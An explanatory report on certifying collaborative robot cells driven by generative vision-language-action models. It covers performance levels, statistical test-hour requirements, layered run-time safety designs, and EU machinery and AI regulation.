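# Certifying collaborative robots that rely on generative models: explainability and run-time assurance

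## Collaborative robots, generative control models and what certification means

A collaborative robot, or "cobot", is a robot arm that works within reach of people instead of behind a fence. Factories use them to hand over parts, pack boxes, drive screws and load machines, usually at a bench where a worker does the rest of the job. Traditionally an engineer programmed each motion in advance. A growing number of arms now get their motions from a generative model, a neural network that has learned from recorded demonstrations and produces new movements from camera images and a written or spoken instruction. This makes the arms far more flexible and much harder to certify. Safety engineers certify a control system by listing the ways it can fail and estimating how often each will happen, and nobody knows how to draw up such a list for a network with billions of learned parameters.

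### From the cage to the shared workspace

A conventional industrial robot works inside a cage. A switch stops the robot when someone opens the gate, so the protection hardly depends on how the robot was moving. A collaborative application is a robot task in which a person and a moving robot share the same space. It has no gate, so the protection has to come from sensors, the control system and the arm itself. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the international standard for robot cells, has separate clauses for three techniques. Under hand-guided control, the operator leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it has stopped before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps force and pressure below a limit for each part of the body.

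The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised that standard, ISO 10218, in 2025 and dropped the term "collaborative robot" ("cobot"). ISO (2025) explains that collaboration belongs to the application and not to the robot alone, so an engineer can validate only the application as collaborative. The same arm with the same force limits could carry either of the loads ISO uses to show how risk varies: a hot metal bolt, which is harmful despite being small, or a large but harmless box of paper tissues.

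Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that an application includes the tool at the end of the arm, the intended use, the workpieces and the task program. An application becomes a robot cell once it has safeguards to protect people. A cell may have a fence, but laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

A generative model changes one of these ingredients, the task program. In an ordinary cell, the program is a file that an engineer can read, run and freeze, but with a generative model it consists of a network and whatever instruction the operator types that day.

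### One control cycle

A generative policy is a learned controller that samples robot actions from a distribution conditioned on what the robot senses. If it takes images and a language instruction as inputs, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA). *π0* (2024) introduced a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that runs on several arms, including the UR5e and the Franka, which are both common in collaborative applications.

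The UR5e has one camera on its wrist and another in an over-the-shoulder position. At the start of each cycle, the model receives the current image from each camera, the joint readings and an instruction such as "pick up the napkin". A pretrained network of 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", handles the joint readings and produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions output all at once. In π0 the chunk holds 50 actions, and for this arm each action has seven numbers. A low-level controller, which is ordinary engineered software running hundreds of times a second, then turns each action into motor currents. The cycle then repeats with new images.

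Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, describe such a policy as a random draw. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the chunk $A$ is

$$A = (a_1, \dots, a_H), \qquad A \sim \pi_\theta(A \mid h, g),$$

where $h$ is the history of what the robot has sensed and done, $g$ is the task, $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters and $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk. The robot carries out the first $K$ of these actions, anything from one to all $H$, before the policy computes a new chunk.

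The choice of $K$ matters for safety. Planning many actions together gives coordinated motion, but Gao and colleagues point out that the longer the robot follows one chunk, the older the observations behind its movements become. Suppose an arm takes 20 actions a second and carries out 10 from each chunk. By the end of those 10 actions, the images guiding it are half a second old, plus the time it took to compute the chunk. A worker can put a hand in the way in that time. The low-level controller keeps correcting the arm's position, but it has no cameras, so neither it nor the chunk responds to the hand.

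### Three ways of sampling an action

The sign $\sim$ in the formula means "drawn from". *Diffusion Policy* (2023) illustrates why drawing is useful with a robot that must push a T-shaped block towards a target and can go around the block on the left or on the right. Human demonstrators do both. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the demonstrations, which may be a path straight into the block. A generative policy learns the whole distribution instead and draws one route from it. There are three common ways to make the draw.

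A diffusion model starts from a block of random numbers in the shape of an action chunk. During training, engineers add a known amount of noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the robot's observations. In operation the network estimates the noise in the random block, the sampler subtracts part of it, and the process repeats until a clean motion is left. In the notation of *Diffusion Policy*, one step is

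$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right),$$

where $O$ is the observation, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the step, and the last term is a little fresh noise. The 2023 system trained with 100 such steps but needed only 10 in operation, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

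Flow matching also begins with random numbers, but learns a direction of travel. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$. A point on that line is $A^\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the velocity $A - \epsilon$ from the point and the observation. To produce a new motion, the sampler starts at random noise and takes a few short steps along the predicted velocity:

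$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, O).$$

π0 takes ten steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a VLA of 552 billion parameters, takes four. Many recent VLAs work this way, according to *ActionCache* (2026), because a continuous output can express finer motions than a fixed vocabulary of actions.

Token-by-token models work like the language models behind chatbots. A tokenizer divides the range of each command into small intervals and gives each interval a symbol, or token. The network assigns probabilities to the possible first tokens, and a sampler picks one. This repeats for each later token, with probabilities that depend on the tokens already picked. The tokenizer then turns the tokens back into numbers. Gao and colleagues describe how OpenVLA, an open model of this type, outputs one action at a time, with six numbers for the displacement of the hand and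 one for the gripper. The method is slow for longer chunks because it generates tokens one after another, and fifty actions of seven numbers take 350 tokens unless the tokenizer compresses them. An early error can also spread through the rest of the sequence.

Two runs from the same input can differ, for reasons that depend on the method. In flow matching, the difference comes only from the starting noise. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) treats the sampler as an ordinary differential equation, which always produces the same output from the same starting noise. Basic diffusion also adds fresh noise during sampling, although faster versions often leave it out. The output of a token-by-token model varies only if the sampler draws tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

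Left and right are equally good for the block, but not for a worker whose hand is resting to its left.

Removing the randomness doesn't tell an engineer what the policy will output for an image that nobody has tested. The engineer can remove it by fixing the starting noise or by using a policy that predicts a single chunk directly. This may reduce performance only slightly on some tasks. Gao and colleagues report that on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, one such direct predictor succeeded about as often as a diffusion version of the same model. But either method makes the output repeatable only for identical inputs, and two camera images of a real bench are practically never identical.

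### Four jobs for a generative model

A generative model can plan a robot's tasks as well as choose its motions. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) distinguish between models that output low-level actions, models that plan, and integrated models that do both. A planner breaks a broad request into smaller ones. In some of the π0 experiments, a separate vision-language model turned "bus the table" into steps such as "pick up the napkin", and π0 carried them out. Other planners select from a fixed set of skills or write a short program that calls them.

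Besides control and explanation, generative models can be used to predict how a person will move and to produce test scenarios, such as near-collisions that would be too rare or too dangerous to stage. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers all four uses.

How an error reaches a person depends on what the generative model is used for. A bad motion reaches the joints within a fraction of a second. A bad plan can consist entirely of well-executed motions, such as those that hand someone the wrong chemical, so a limit on speed or force won't catch it. A bad forecast of human movement does harm only if the robot's speed or path depends on it. A bad test scenario doesn't move the robot, but it can leave a gap in the evidence that someone later relies on. The discussion below deals mainly with motion choice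 and planning, and covers human-movement prediction where a safety mechanism uses it.

Industrial use of these models is still at an early stage. Kube and colleagues used a language-model pipeline, which they checked against expert judgements, to help score 324 models capable of manipulation against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

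### What a performance level measures

Certification starts with a risk assessment. The engineer sets out what the machine is for, lists the ways it could hurt someone, estimates each risk and reduces those that are too high. To reduce a risk, the engineer first improves the design, then adds safeguards, then provides warnings and instructions.

A robot arm that packs metal parts at a bench could crush a worker's fingers against the table when the worker leans in to straighten a part. To prevent this, an engineer puts a laser scanner at the edge of the work area. When someone steps inside, the scanner signals a safety controller, which makes the drives stop the arm. This chain is a safety function, a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

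ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems to which ISO 10218 refers, grades the reliability of the chain that carries out each safety function by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The required level depends on how severe the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. For a serious injury, frequent exposure and some chance of escape, the required level is PL d.

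Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For PL d, the range runs from one in ten million up to one in a million. "Dangerous" here means that the function would not stop the arm when it should; whether anyone is hurt depends on someone stepping in before the fault comes to light. Suppose the suppliers give a PFH_D of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for the scanner, $1 \times 10^{-8}$ for the safety controller and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the stop function in the drives. The engineer adds them:

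$$\text{PFH}_D = 8 \times 10^{-8} + 1 \times 10^{-8} + 2 \times 10^{-7} = 2.9 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is within the range for PL d. In a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, it amounts to about one dangerous failure every 860 years.

The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut. It doesn't cover software mistakes, which ISO 13849-1 addresses through written specifications, coding rules, reviews and tests. A generative policy can drive the arm into someone's hand even when every component works, so supplier data sheets can't provide a PFH_D for it. There is also no specification of the usual kind to review it against, because training data took the place of one. This need not prevent certification of the packing cell, because the chain from scanner to drives runs without the policy.

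### Who certifies what

ISO writes standards but does not certify anything. Certification is the job of the robot's maker, the integrator who builds the cell and, in some cases, an independent test body.

The maker is responsible for the arm. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" and includes requirements for the arm's built-in safety functions and methods for measuring its stopping time and distance. The maker cannot know whether the arm will hold tissues or hot bolts, so it cannot guarantee that the finished application is safe.

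That falls to the integrator under Part 2. The integrator chooses the gripper, the layout and the task program, carries out the risk assessment for the whole cell, sets the parameters of the safety functions and validates the result. ISO notes that the company using the cell can also be its integrator, so a factory that sets up its own arms takes on both roles. This can cause problems with VLAs, because a worker can give the robot a new task by typing a sentence, possibly without realising that the task lies outside the risk assessment. An ordinary robot needs a new program for a new task, so everyone involved can see that the application has changed.

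A test body, such as Intertek, examines the evidence and issues a certificate if a product meets the requirements named in the certificate. The product may be a single scanner, an arm or a complete cell, so readers of a sales brochure that calls a robot "certified" need to know which of these the certificate covers. A certificate for an arm's force-limiting function is good evidence about that function but no evidence about what a VLA will do with the arm. The law where the machine is sold or used determines whether a test body must be involved.

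Engineers who want to use a generative policy in a collaborative robot cell can try to understand the policy or try to make the cell safe whatever the policy outputs. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's internal computation. Explainability is how well a person can get a usable and accurate account of why the model produced a particular output. Run-time assurance is a trusted mechanism that monitors an untrusted controller during operation and corrects or replaces its commands.

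## Whether the generative model belongs to the safety function

An engineer who puts a VLA on the packing bench has to decide whether the certificate will depend on a learned model. In one design, the VLA may command any motion, and a separate conventional safety function, such as the chain from laser scanner to drives, keeps the worker safe. In the other, a learned model helps protect the worker. A neural network might detect hands in the camera image and trigger the stop, or the engineer might rely on the VLA itself to steer around people. The learned model is then part of the safety function and has to meet that function's reliability target.

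The packing cell's scanner chain had a PFH_D of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one dangerous failure in 860 years of operation. In the worst case, the VLA sends the arm towards the worker's hand in every cycle, and the chain stops the arm each time unless it has failed. Leaving aside design errors in the chain, the engineer should therefore expect such an injury no more than about once in 860 years, whatever the model does. A better VLA would make the cell more productive, but the safety calculation doesn't depend on it. If the engineer instead relies on the VLA to avoid the hand, the calculation must use the VLA's own rate of dangerous motions, which someone has to determine.

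### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers

Both designs fall within the scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A language model that drafts code for the safety controller is an example of the third case. Engineers can review and test that code in the usual way, and the model isn't running when the cell is.

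ISO/IEC also offer a finer classification by "usage level". The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the packing bench.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the packing bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that detects hands and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
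| B1, B2 | Development tool only | A language model that drafts code for the safety controller |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A VLA whose motions affect how often the scanner chain has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A language model on another computer that writes the shift report |

A VLA behind a scanner fits ISO/IEC's own example of level C, an AI technique that changes the demand rate (how often a safety system has to act), although it might look like level D because it has no access to the safety controller. The demand rate can matter for the certificate because relays and brakes wear out with use, so their failure rate depends on how many times a year they operate. An engineer who assumed ten stops an hour and gets a hundred has to redo the PFH_D calculation.

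The classification has a second axis, for the technology. AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. Where they can't show compliance directly, ISO/IEC suggest choosing the properties that the AI needs for the application and deriving acceptance criteria from them. TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it. An engineer who wants a learned hand detector at level A1 therefore gets a vocabulary and a list of methods from TR 5469, but no threshold for acceptance. The law may also add conditions for learned safety components.

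ISO/IEC is developing a successor that will contain requirements, the technical specification TS 22440. It planned TS 22440 as a single document, then split it into parts in May 2024. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the project. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI describes the series as joint work by the international committees for AI and for functional safety, with the same three cases in its scope. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a manufacturer can prepare for it but can't sensibly certify against it.

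### How many hours of testing it would take

Without a pass mark for the model's design, an engineer could try to measure its failure rate by running the robot and counting. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, the engineer can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a probability below $\alpha$, the upper bound on the rate is

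$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{T}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln \alpha$ is about 3. Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, therefore takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. For 99.999% confidence, it takes 11.5 million hours. A cell that runs 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years to accumulate 3 million hours, and a hundred identical cells would take 7.5 years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7 million hours.

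Scanner suppliers calculate a PFH_D from known failure rates for electronic parts, and account for duplicate channels and self-tests that catch faults early. Demonstrating the $8 \times 10^{-8}$ in the packing example by testing alone would take more than 37 million hours. A neural network has no equivalent set of parts with known failure rates, so the argument for its safety has to rely much more on testing.

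Operating hours can feasibly demonstrate the failure rate required for the lowest grade, PL a. It allows up to $10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per hour, which takes 30,000 hours to show at 95% confidence, and ten cells could log that in nine months. But PL a is meant for slight injuries, rare exposure and hazards that people can avoid, so it is not adequate for an arm that can crush fingers and that people work beside all day.

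The tests also need people, or convincing dummies, to keep reaching in during those hours. A hand detector that can no longer detect hands looks the same as a working one while nobody is at the bench, so three million hours in an empty room would provide almost no evidence about its reliability.

### What success rates leave out

Papers on VLAs usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task, and seldom report failure-free hours. The two are hard to compare, but a rough conversion indicates the gap. Suppose a paper reports 1,000 one-minute attempts, none of which would have hurt anyone. Over those roughly 17 hours of operation, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.18 dangerous failures per hour, 180,000 times the limit for PL d.

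A high success rate doesn't help much. A robot that makes one attempt a minute and succeeds 99% of the time still fails about once every 100 minutes. If only one in a thousand of those failures endangered a person, the rate would be $6 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, or 600 times the limit. Task success also doesn't measure safety, since an arm can drop a part without hurting anyone, or pack every part while passing a few centimetres from someone's face each time. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid-robot company, similarly distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case.

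Simulation can supply test hours faster. A thousand simulated cells running in parallel at normal speed would complete 3 million hours in about four months. However, the resulting bound is on failures in the simulator, and it applies to the factory only to the extent that the simulated cameras, contacts and people behave like real ones.

### Why the evidence doesn't keep

Even 3 million clean hours would be weaker evidence for a generative policy than for a scanner, partly because the policy samples its actions. Suppose that, for a certain position of the worker's hand, one draw in 10,000 sends the arm the wrong way. An engineer could repeat that situation 1,000 times and still have a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. The formula for $\lambda_{\max}$ still works, since it already treats failures as random, but the ordinary engineering practice of passing a test case once and ticking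 it off becomes less reliable. The formula also assumes that the factory uses the same sampler settings as the test, so changing the number of denoising steps, even just to speed up the policy, would call the earlier test hours into question.

Retraining is worse because new parameters make a new policy, so strictly the count goes back to zero. A company that updated its model every month would need about 9,000 cells running for the whole month before each release. A small change in average performance doesn't rule out a large change in one rare situation, which weakens the argument that most of the old evidence still applies after a small update. ISO/IEC make the same objection to systems that keep learning in operation, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

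The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble those in later use. Suppose sunlight glares off the bench for one hour in every thousand, and the policy makes a dangerous motion once per hundred hours of glare. This adds $10^{-5}$ dangerous motions per hour, ten times the limit for PL d. A test programme in a windowless laboratory could log its 3 million hours without exposing the problem. New gloves or a different gripper might have the same effect. More data from ordinary shifts won't necessarily help, because ISO/IEC point out that reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but critical ones.

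A learned component may still be certifiable. A hand detector's task is much narrower than a VLA's, and engineers can freeze its parameters and test it under controlled conditions, so bounding its failure rate is a more realistic goal than bounding a VLA's. Testing looks hopeless as the main argument for certifying the VLA itself to PL d.

### What the research literature offers a certifier

The survey by Kube and colleagues, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, gives some idea of how much other evidence a certifier could draw on. They had a language model, GPT-5.1, read papers on 324 robot models and decide whether each model met each of 149 criteria. It checked one paper against one criterion per session, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and was instructed to answer "no" unless the paper clearly supported a "yes". The 48,276 decisions took more than five days.

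To check the method, an expert judged three of the papers by hand, those on π0, OpenVLA and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5. GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on 96.6% of the 447 decisions, but always answering "no" would have scored 93%, because the expert said "yes" only 31 times. The error rates that Kube and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.1 found 24 of the 31 and added eight that the expert had rejected. They treat their scores as cautious lower bounds, although GPT-5.1's total on these three papers was almost equal to the expert's. The method seems good enough for identifying broad patterns but unreliable for any single verdict. For π0, the expert found four fulfilled criteria and GPT-5.1 found three, but only one criterion was on both lists.

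Of the 149 criteria, 18 concern safety and compliance, and only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met any of them. Sirius-Fleet, which tries to predict anomalies and lets human experts step in, met the most, with four. One criterion requires continuous safety evaluation in real time, with an immediate slowdown, stop or new plan if a risk arises. GPT-5.1 found text relevant to this criterion in 81% of the papers but judged that only one model met it.

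GPT-5.1 judged what the papers say, not what the robots do, so the result doesn't mean that 97% of these models are unsafe. A laboratory paper about learning to fold towels has little reason to discuss plant safety signals. Several of the criteria also describe equipment around the model: independent safety mechanisms, a gate that checks actions separately from the model that produces them, and safety logic that stays in force after retraining. An integrator could add all of these to a VLA whose paper never mentions them. The finding does mean that an engineer who wants to certify the model itself will get very little help from the literature.

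### Putting a deterministic layer underneath

Khan and colleagues reviewed 103 studies and favour separating the generative model from the safety function. In the layered design they recommend, the model informs high-level decisions, while a deterministic controller below it, which always gives the same output for the same input, enforces the hard limits as the arm moves. Engineers formally verify this controller. A run-time filter checks the model's outputs and intervenes when one would break a limit. The generative model adds foresight and flexibility, but the safety of the cell doesn't depend on the model's outputs being correct.

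The review supports the logic of this design better than its performance. Only 24 of the 103 studies used physical robots. Another 55 reported simulations, and the remaining 24 proposed frameworks without quantitative tests. Experiments on physical robots typically had between 10 and 20 participants. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that generative models have not yet been integrated with certified run-time assurance. The case for layering rests mainly on the argument from the packing cell that if the lower layer works, the robot stays safe however badly the upper layer performs. That argument can fail in three places.

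#### Shared sensors

If the VLA and the safety function use the same camera, sun glare can make both miss a person's hand at the same time. The VLA then moves the robot into the space where the hand is, and the safety function doesn't stop it. If each misses a hand once in 1,000 times and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a million times. If instead a tenth of the misses come from glare that affects both, they miss it together about once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often.

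The engineer can give the safety function its own computer, power supply and sensor, preferably a sensor that works on a different principle from the VLA's cameras, such as a laser scanner. But sharing these parts matters less if the engineer never multiplies the two probabilities. In the packing cell, the safety function, including the scanner, has to meet PL d on its own, without relying on the VLA working correctly. The VLA could then read the scanner's data too, as long as it can't write anything back.

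No software barrier can stop the VLA from physically interfering with the safety function. The VLA moves the arm, and the arm can block the sensor, for example by holding a large carton in front of the scanner. The engineer has to prevent this through the layout or have the safety controller stop the robot when the scanner's view is blocked.

#### Frequent stops

A safety layer that ignores the model's planned actions will often stop the arm when no harm was imminent. At 30 stops an hour and 20 seconds each, the cell loses a sixth of its working time. Stops can also create new problems, because an arm frozen halfway through a motion may be in a situation that was absent from the policy's training. And people who find a safeguard annoying are tempted to disable it. Kube and colleagues report that authors writing about industrial robots also complain about overly conservative stops.

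Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, which describes a project for Hitachi, shows the trade-off between safety and productivity in simulation. A robot arm had to move a cube to a target while a person entered the workspace in various ways. The researchers trained its motion planner by trial and error, then wrapped it in a "safety envelope" of protective and monitoring measures based on TR 5469. Over 10,000 scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them combined raised it further. The share in which the arm completed its task fell, partly because the envelope intervened in scenarios that the planner would have handled safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no figures, so it's hard to judge whether it would be acceptable in a factory. Even if every scenario had lasted a minute, 10,000 would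 total only 167 hours, so the test is useful for comparing designs but far too short to establish a failure rate.

Stops can be reduced by slowing the arm down before stopping it, or by improving the VLA so that it keeps its distance and the safety layer intervenes less often. A learned forecast of where the worker will move next could help with both. None of this needs a PL d rating as long as no model can override the scanner chain, because a model that can only add stops or avoid the need for them can be wrong without removing any protection. Letting a learned model cancel a stop, for instance because it has classified the object in the scanner's field as a carton and not a hand, would probably be the most effective way to keep the cell running, but it would make the model part of the safety function.

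#### Hazards that the safety layer can't measure

A scanner measures distance, and a force-limiting arm measures load. Neither can detect that a part is hot or that a screwdriver is pointing at someone. One criterion in the survey by Kube and colleagues is that a robot should refuse instructions such as grabbing a knife and throwing it, but a scanner cannot distinguish a knife from a paper tissue. Khan and colleagues add a less obvious hazard, which is that a robot may stay within every physical limit and still move so unpredictably that the people next to it become stressed and lose track of what it is doing.

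Stopping isn't always safe either. An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop safely by braking, unless it has already trapped someone's hand. A humanoid robot needs active control to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone nearby.

The engineer can deal with many of these hazards before the safety layer has to act. If no knives are within reach, no instruction can make the robot throw one. A blunt gripper and a fixed list of permitted parts remove further hazards, and the engineer can base the speed limit on the most dangerous part on the list and apply it whatever the arm is holding. A learned monitor that recognises risky objects can be added, provided the risk is already acceptable without it.

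These safeguards all work by restricting what the robot may do, whereas a factory usually buys a VLA so that its robot can do more. The restrictions matter little at a bench with six kinds of metal part. But in a workshop where people hand the robot whatever is lying around and tell it what to do, some hazards can be controlled only by recognising them. A learned model then has to perform part of the safety function, so the engineer needs a failure rate for it after all.

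## What law and international standards require

In the European Union, keeping a learned model out of the safety function also affects who has to assess the robot. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It lets makers assess most machines themselves. The maker carries out the risk assessment, designs the machine to meet the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. An integrator who builds a robot cell counts as its maker, and so does a factory that builds one for its own use.

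### Which robots need an outside assessor

Annex I of the Regulation lists the products for which self-assessment may not be enough. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions (item 5), and machinery with such systems built in (item 6). Robots as such aren't in the annex, even if a neural network controls them. For everything in Part A, the maker must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the learned safety system.

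Part B includes logic units that ensure safety functions and conventional devices that detect people. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the maker of a Part B product may assess it alone only after fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

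The table applies these categories to the packing cell. It assumes that a trained neural network counts as "self-evolving", which manufacturers dispute.

| Part of the packing cell | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional laser scanner, sold separately | Part B, item 15 | Its maker, or a notified body if harmonised standards leave gaps |
| Learned hand detector that triggers the stop, sold separately | Part A, item 5 | A notified body |
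| Learned hand detector that the integrator builds into the cell | Part A, item 6 | A notified body, for the detector only |
| VLA that the integrator relies on to steer around people | Part A, item 6 | A notified body, for the VLA's safety function |
| VLA behind a scanner chain, with no safety function | Not listed | The integrator |

An integrator who buys an already certified hand detector doesn't need a second certificate just for installing it. The Regulation also exempts machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably covers many of the robots in papers on VLAs.

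The last row of the table is the commercially attractive one, but a robot can fall outside it without the integrator noticing. Under the Regulation, a function is a safety function if it serves a protective measure against a risk and its failure could increase that risk. If the risk assessment for a workshop robot accepts the presence of knives because the language model refuses dangerous instructions, that refusal becomes a protective measure that depends on machine learning. Item 6 may then apply even though the scanner and brakes are conventional. If the integrator overlooks this, the robot may start work without an outside assessor having caught the mistake.

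### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Engineers usually freeze a model's parameters before delivery. CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, argued in April 2025 that only a system that keeps learning in service is self-evolving. It reasoned that lawmakers would have written "AI" if they had meant AI in general. CEMA also objected that a broader reading would require a notified body to assess even the most basic deterministic AI whenever it ensured a safety function.

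The Commission replied that the criterion is whether the machine's action or reaction is predictable, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). If it isn't, the Commission treats the feature as an AI-powered safety feature. CEMA accepted that the rules should cover machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can predict, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what "predictable" means.

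A frozen hand detector always gives the same output for exactly the same image. If that makes it predictable, it falls outside Part A. If predictability instead requires its maker to know in advance what it will output for untested images, almost every neural network that ensures a safety function falls into Part A. CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a set of answers from a webinar by the European standards body, uses the same predictability test but doesn't define it. One participant pointed out that predictability could depend on how much the person making the prediction knows. The reply was that national market surveillance authorities will decide, and the EU Court of Justice if they disagree. According to another answer, the word "partially" sets no threshold, so any degree of self-evolving behaviour is in scope. The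 word is there to stop makers from avoiding the rule by adding a small manual adjustment.

The text of the Regulation supports both sides of the argument over frozen weights. Its risk assessment requirements refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and elsewhere it refers to a "learning phase". Both phrases fit a system that changes after delivery much better than one with frozen weights. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, justify outside assessment by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and freezing the weights doesn't change the first two. Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the usual sense, so it isn't clear that it meets both conditions.

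The wording seems to favour the manufacturers, but the stated reasons favour the Commission. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* takes the broad view, suggesting that a model with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek is a test company that sells services to manufacturers who need to comply, and its reading has no legal force. It also extends the concept to predictive maintenance, which would need a notified body only if it ensured a safety function.

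For now, the maker of a frozen hand detector would be wise to plan for an assessment by a notified body. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but a maker who wrongly assesses the detector without one may have to take it off the market.

### Guidance on AI is late

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation that could narrow this disagreement, and a sub-group is drafting its chapter on AI. By April 2026, the sub-group's members held such a "wide variety of positions" that the leader wrote a base text for them to comment on, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

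Four other draft chapters appeared on 19 October 2026, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption of software and data, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapter on corruption also explains two control-system requirements, but none of the four settles what "self-evolving" means. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a company that sells compliance software, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the AI draft in October. Manufacturers may therefore have to apply the rule in January without the chapter that explains it.

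Several industry associations had asked the Commission to postpone compulsory outside assessment of AI until at least 24 months after the guide settles the topic. In November 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request. It argued that Annex I is already clear, that the guide may only clarify the law, and that notified bodies don't need harmonised standards before they can start. Accreditation can rest on a review of their procedures, their staff's competence and demonstrations on test models.

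The dispute inside the drafting group makes it hard to accept that Annex I is clear. But ETUC has a good point about the delay, because under the industry proposal learned safety functions could enter the market without an outside assessment for as long as experts disagreed about the guide.

### Why machinery moved within the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates AI that protects people from machines. Its Annex I divides product laws into Sections A and B. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A. Only a few of its articles apply to products under Section B, and the technical requirements must be set through the law for that type of product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

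Lawmakers' two main reasons were that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and that the machinery sector is specific enough to deserve its own simpler framework. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, a maker in principle won't need separate assessments of the AI safety component under the AI Act and the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation.

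The Commission must reintroduce the requirements through delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation, which either the European Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity.

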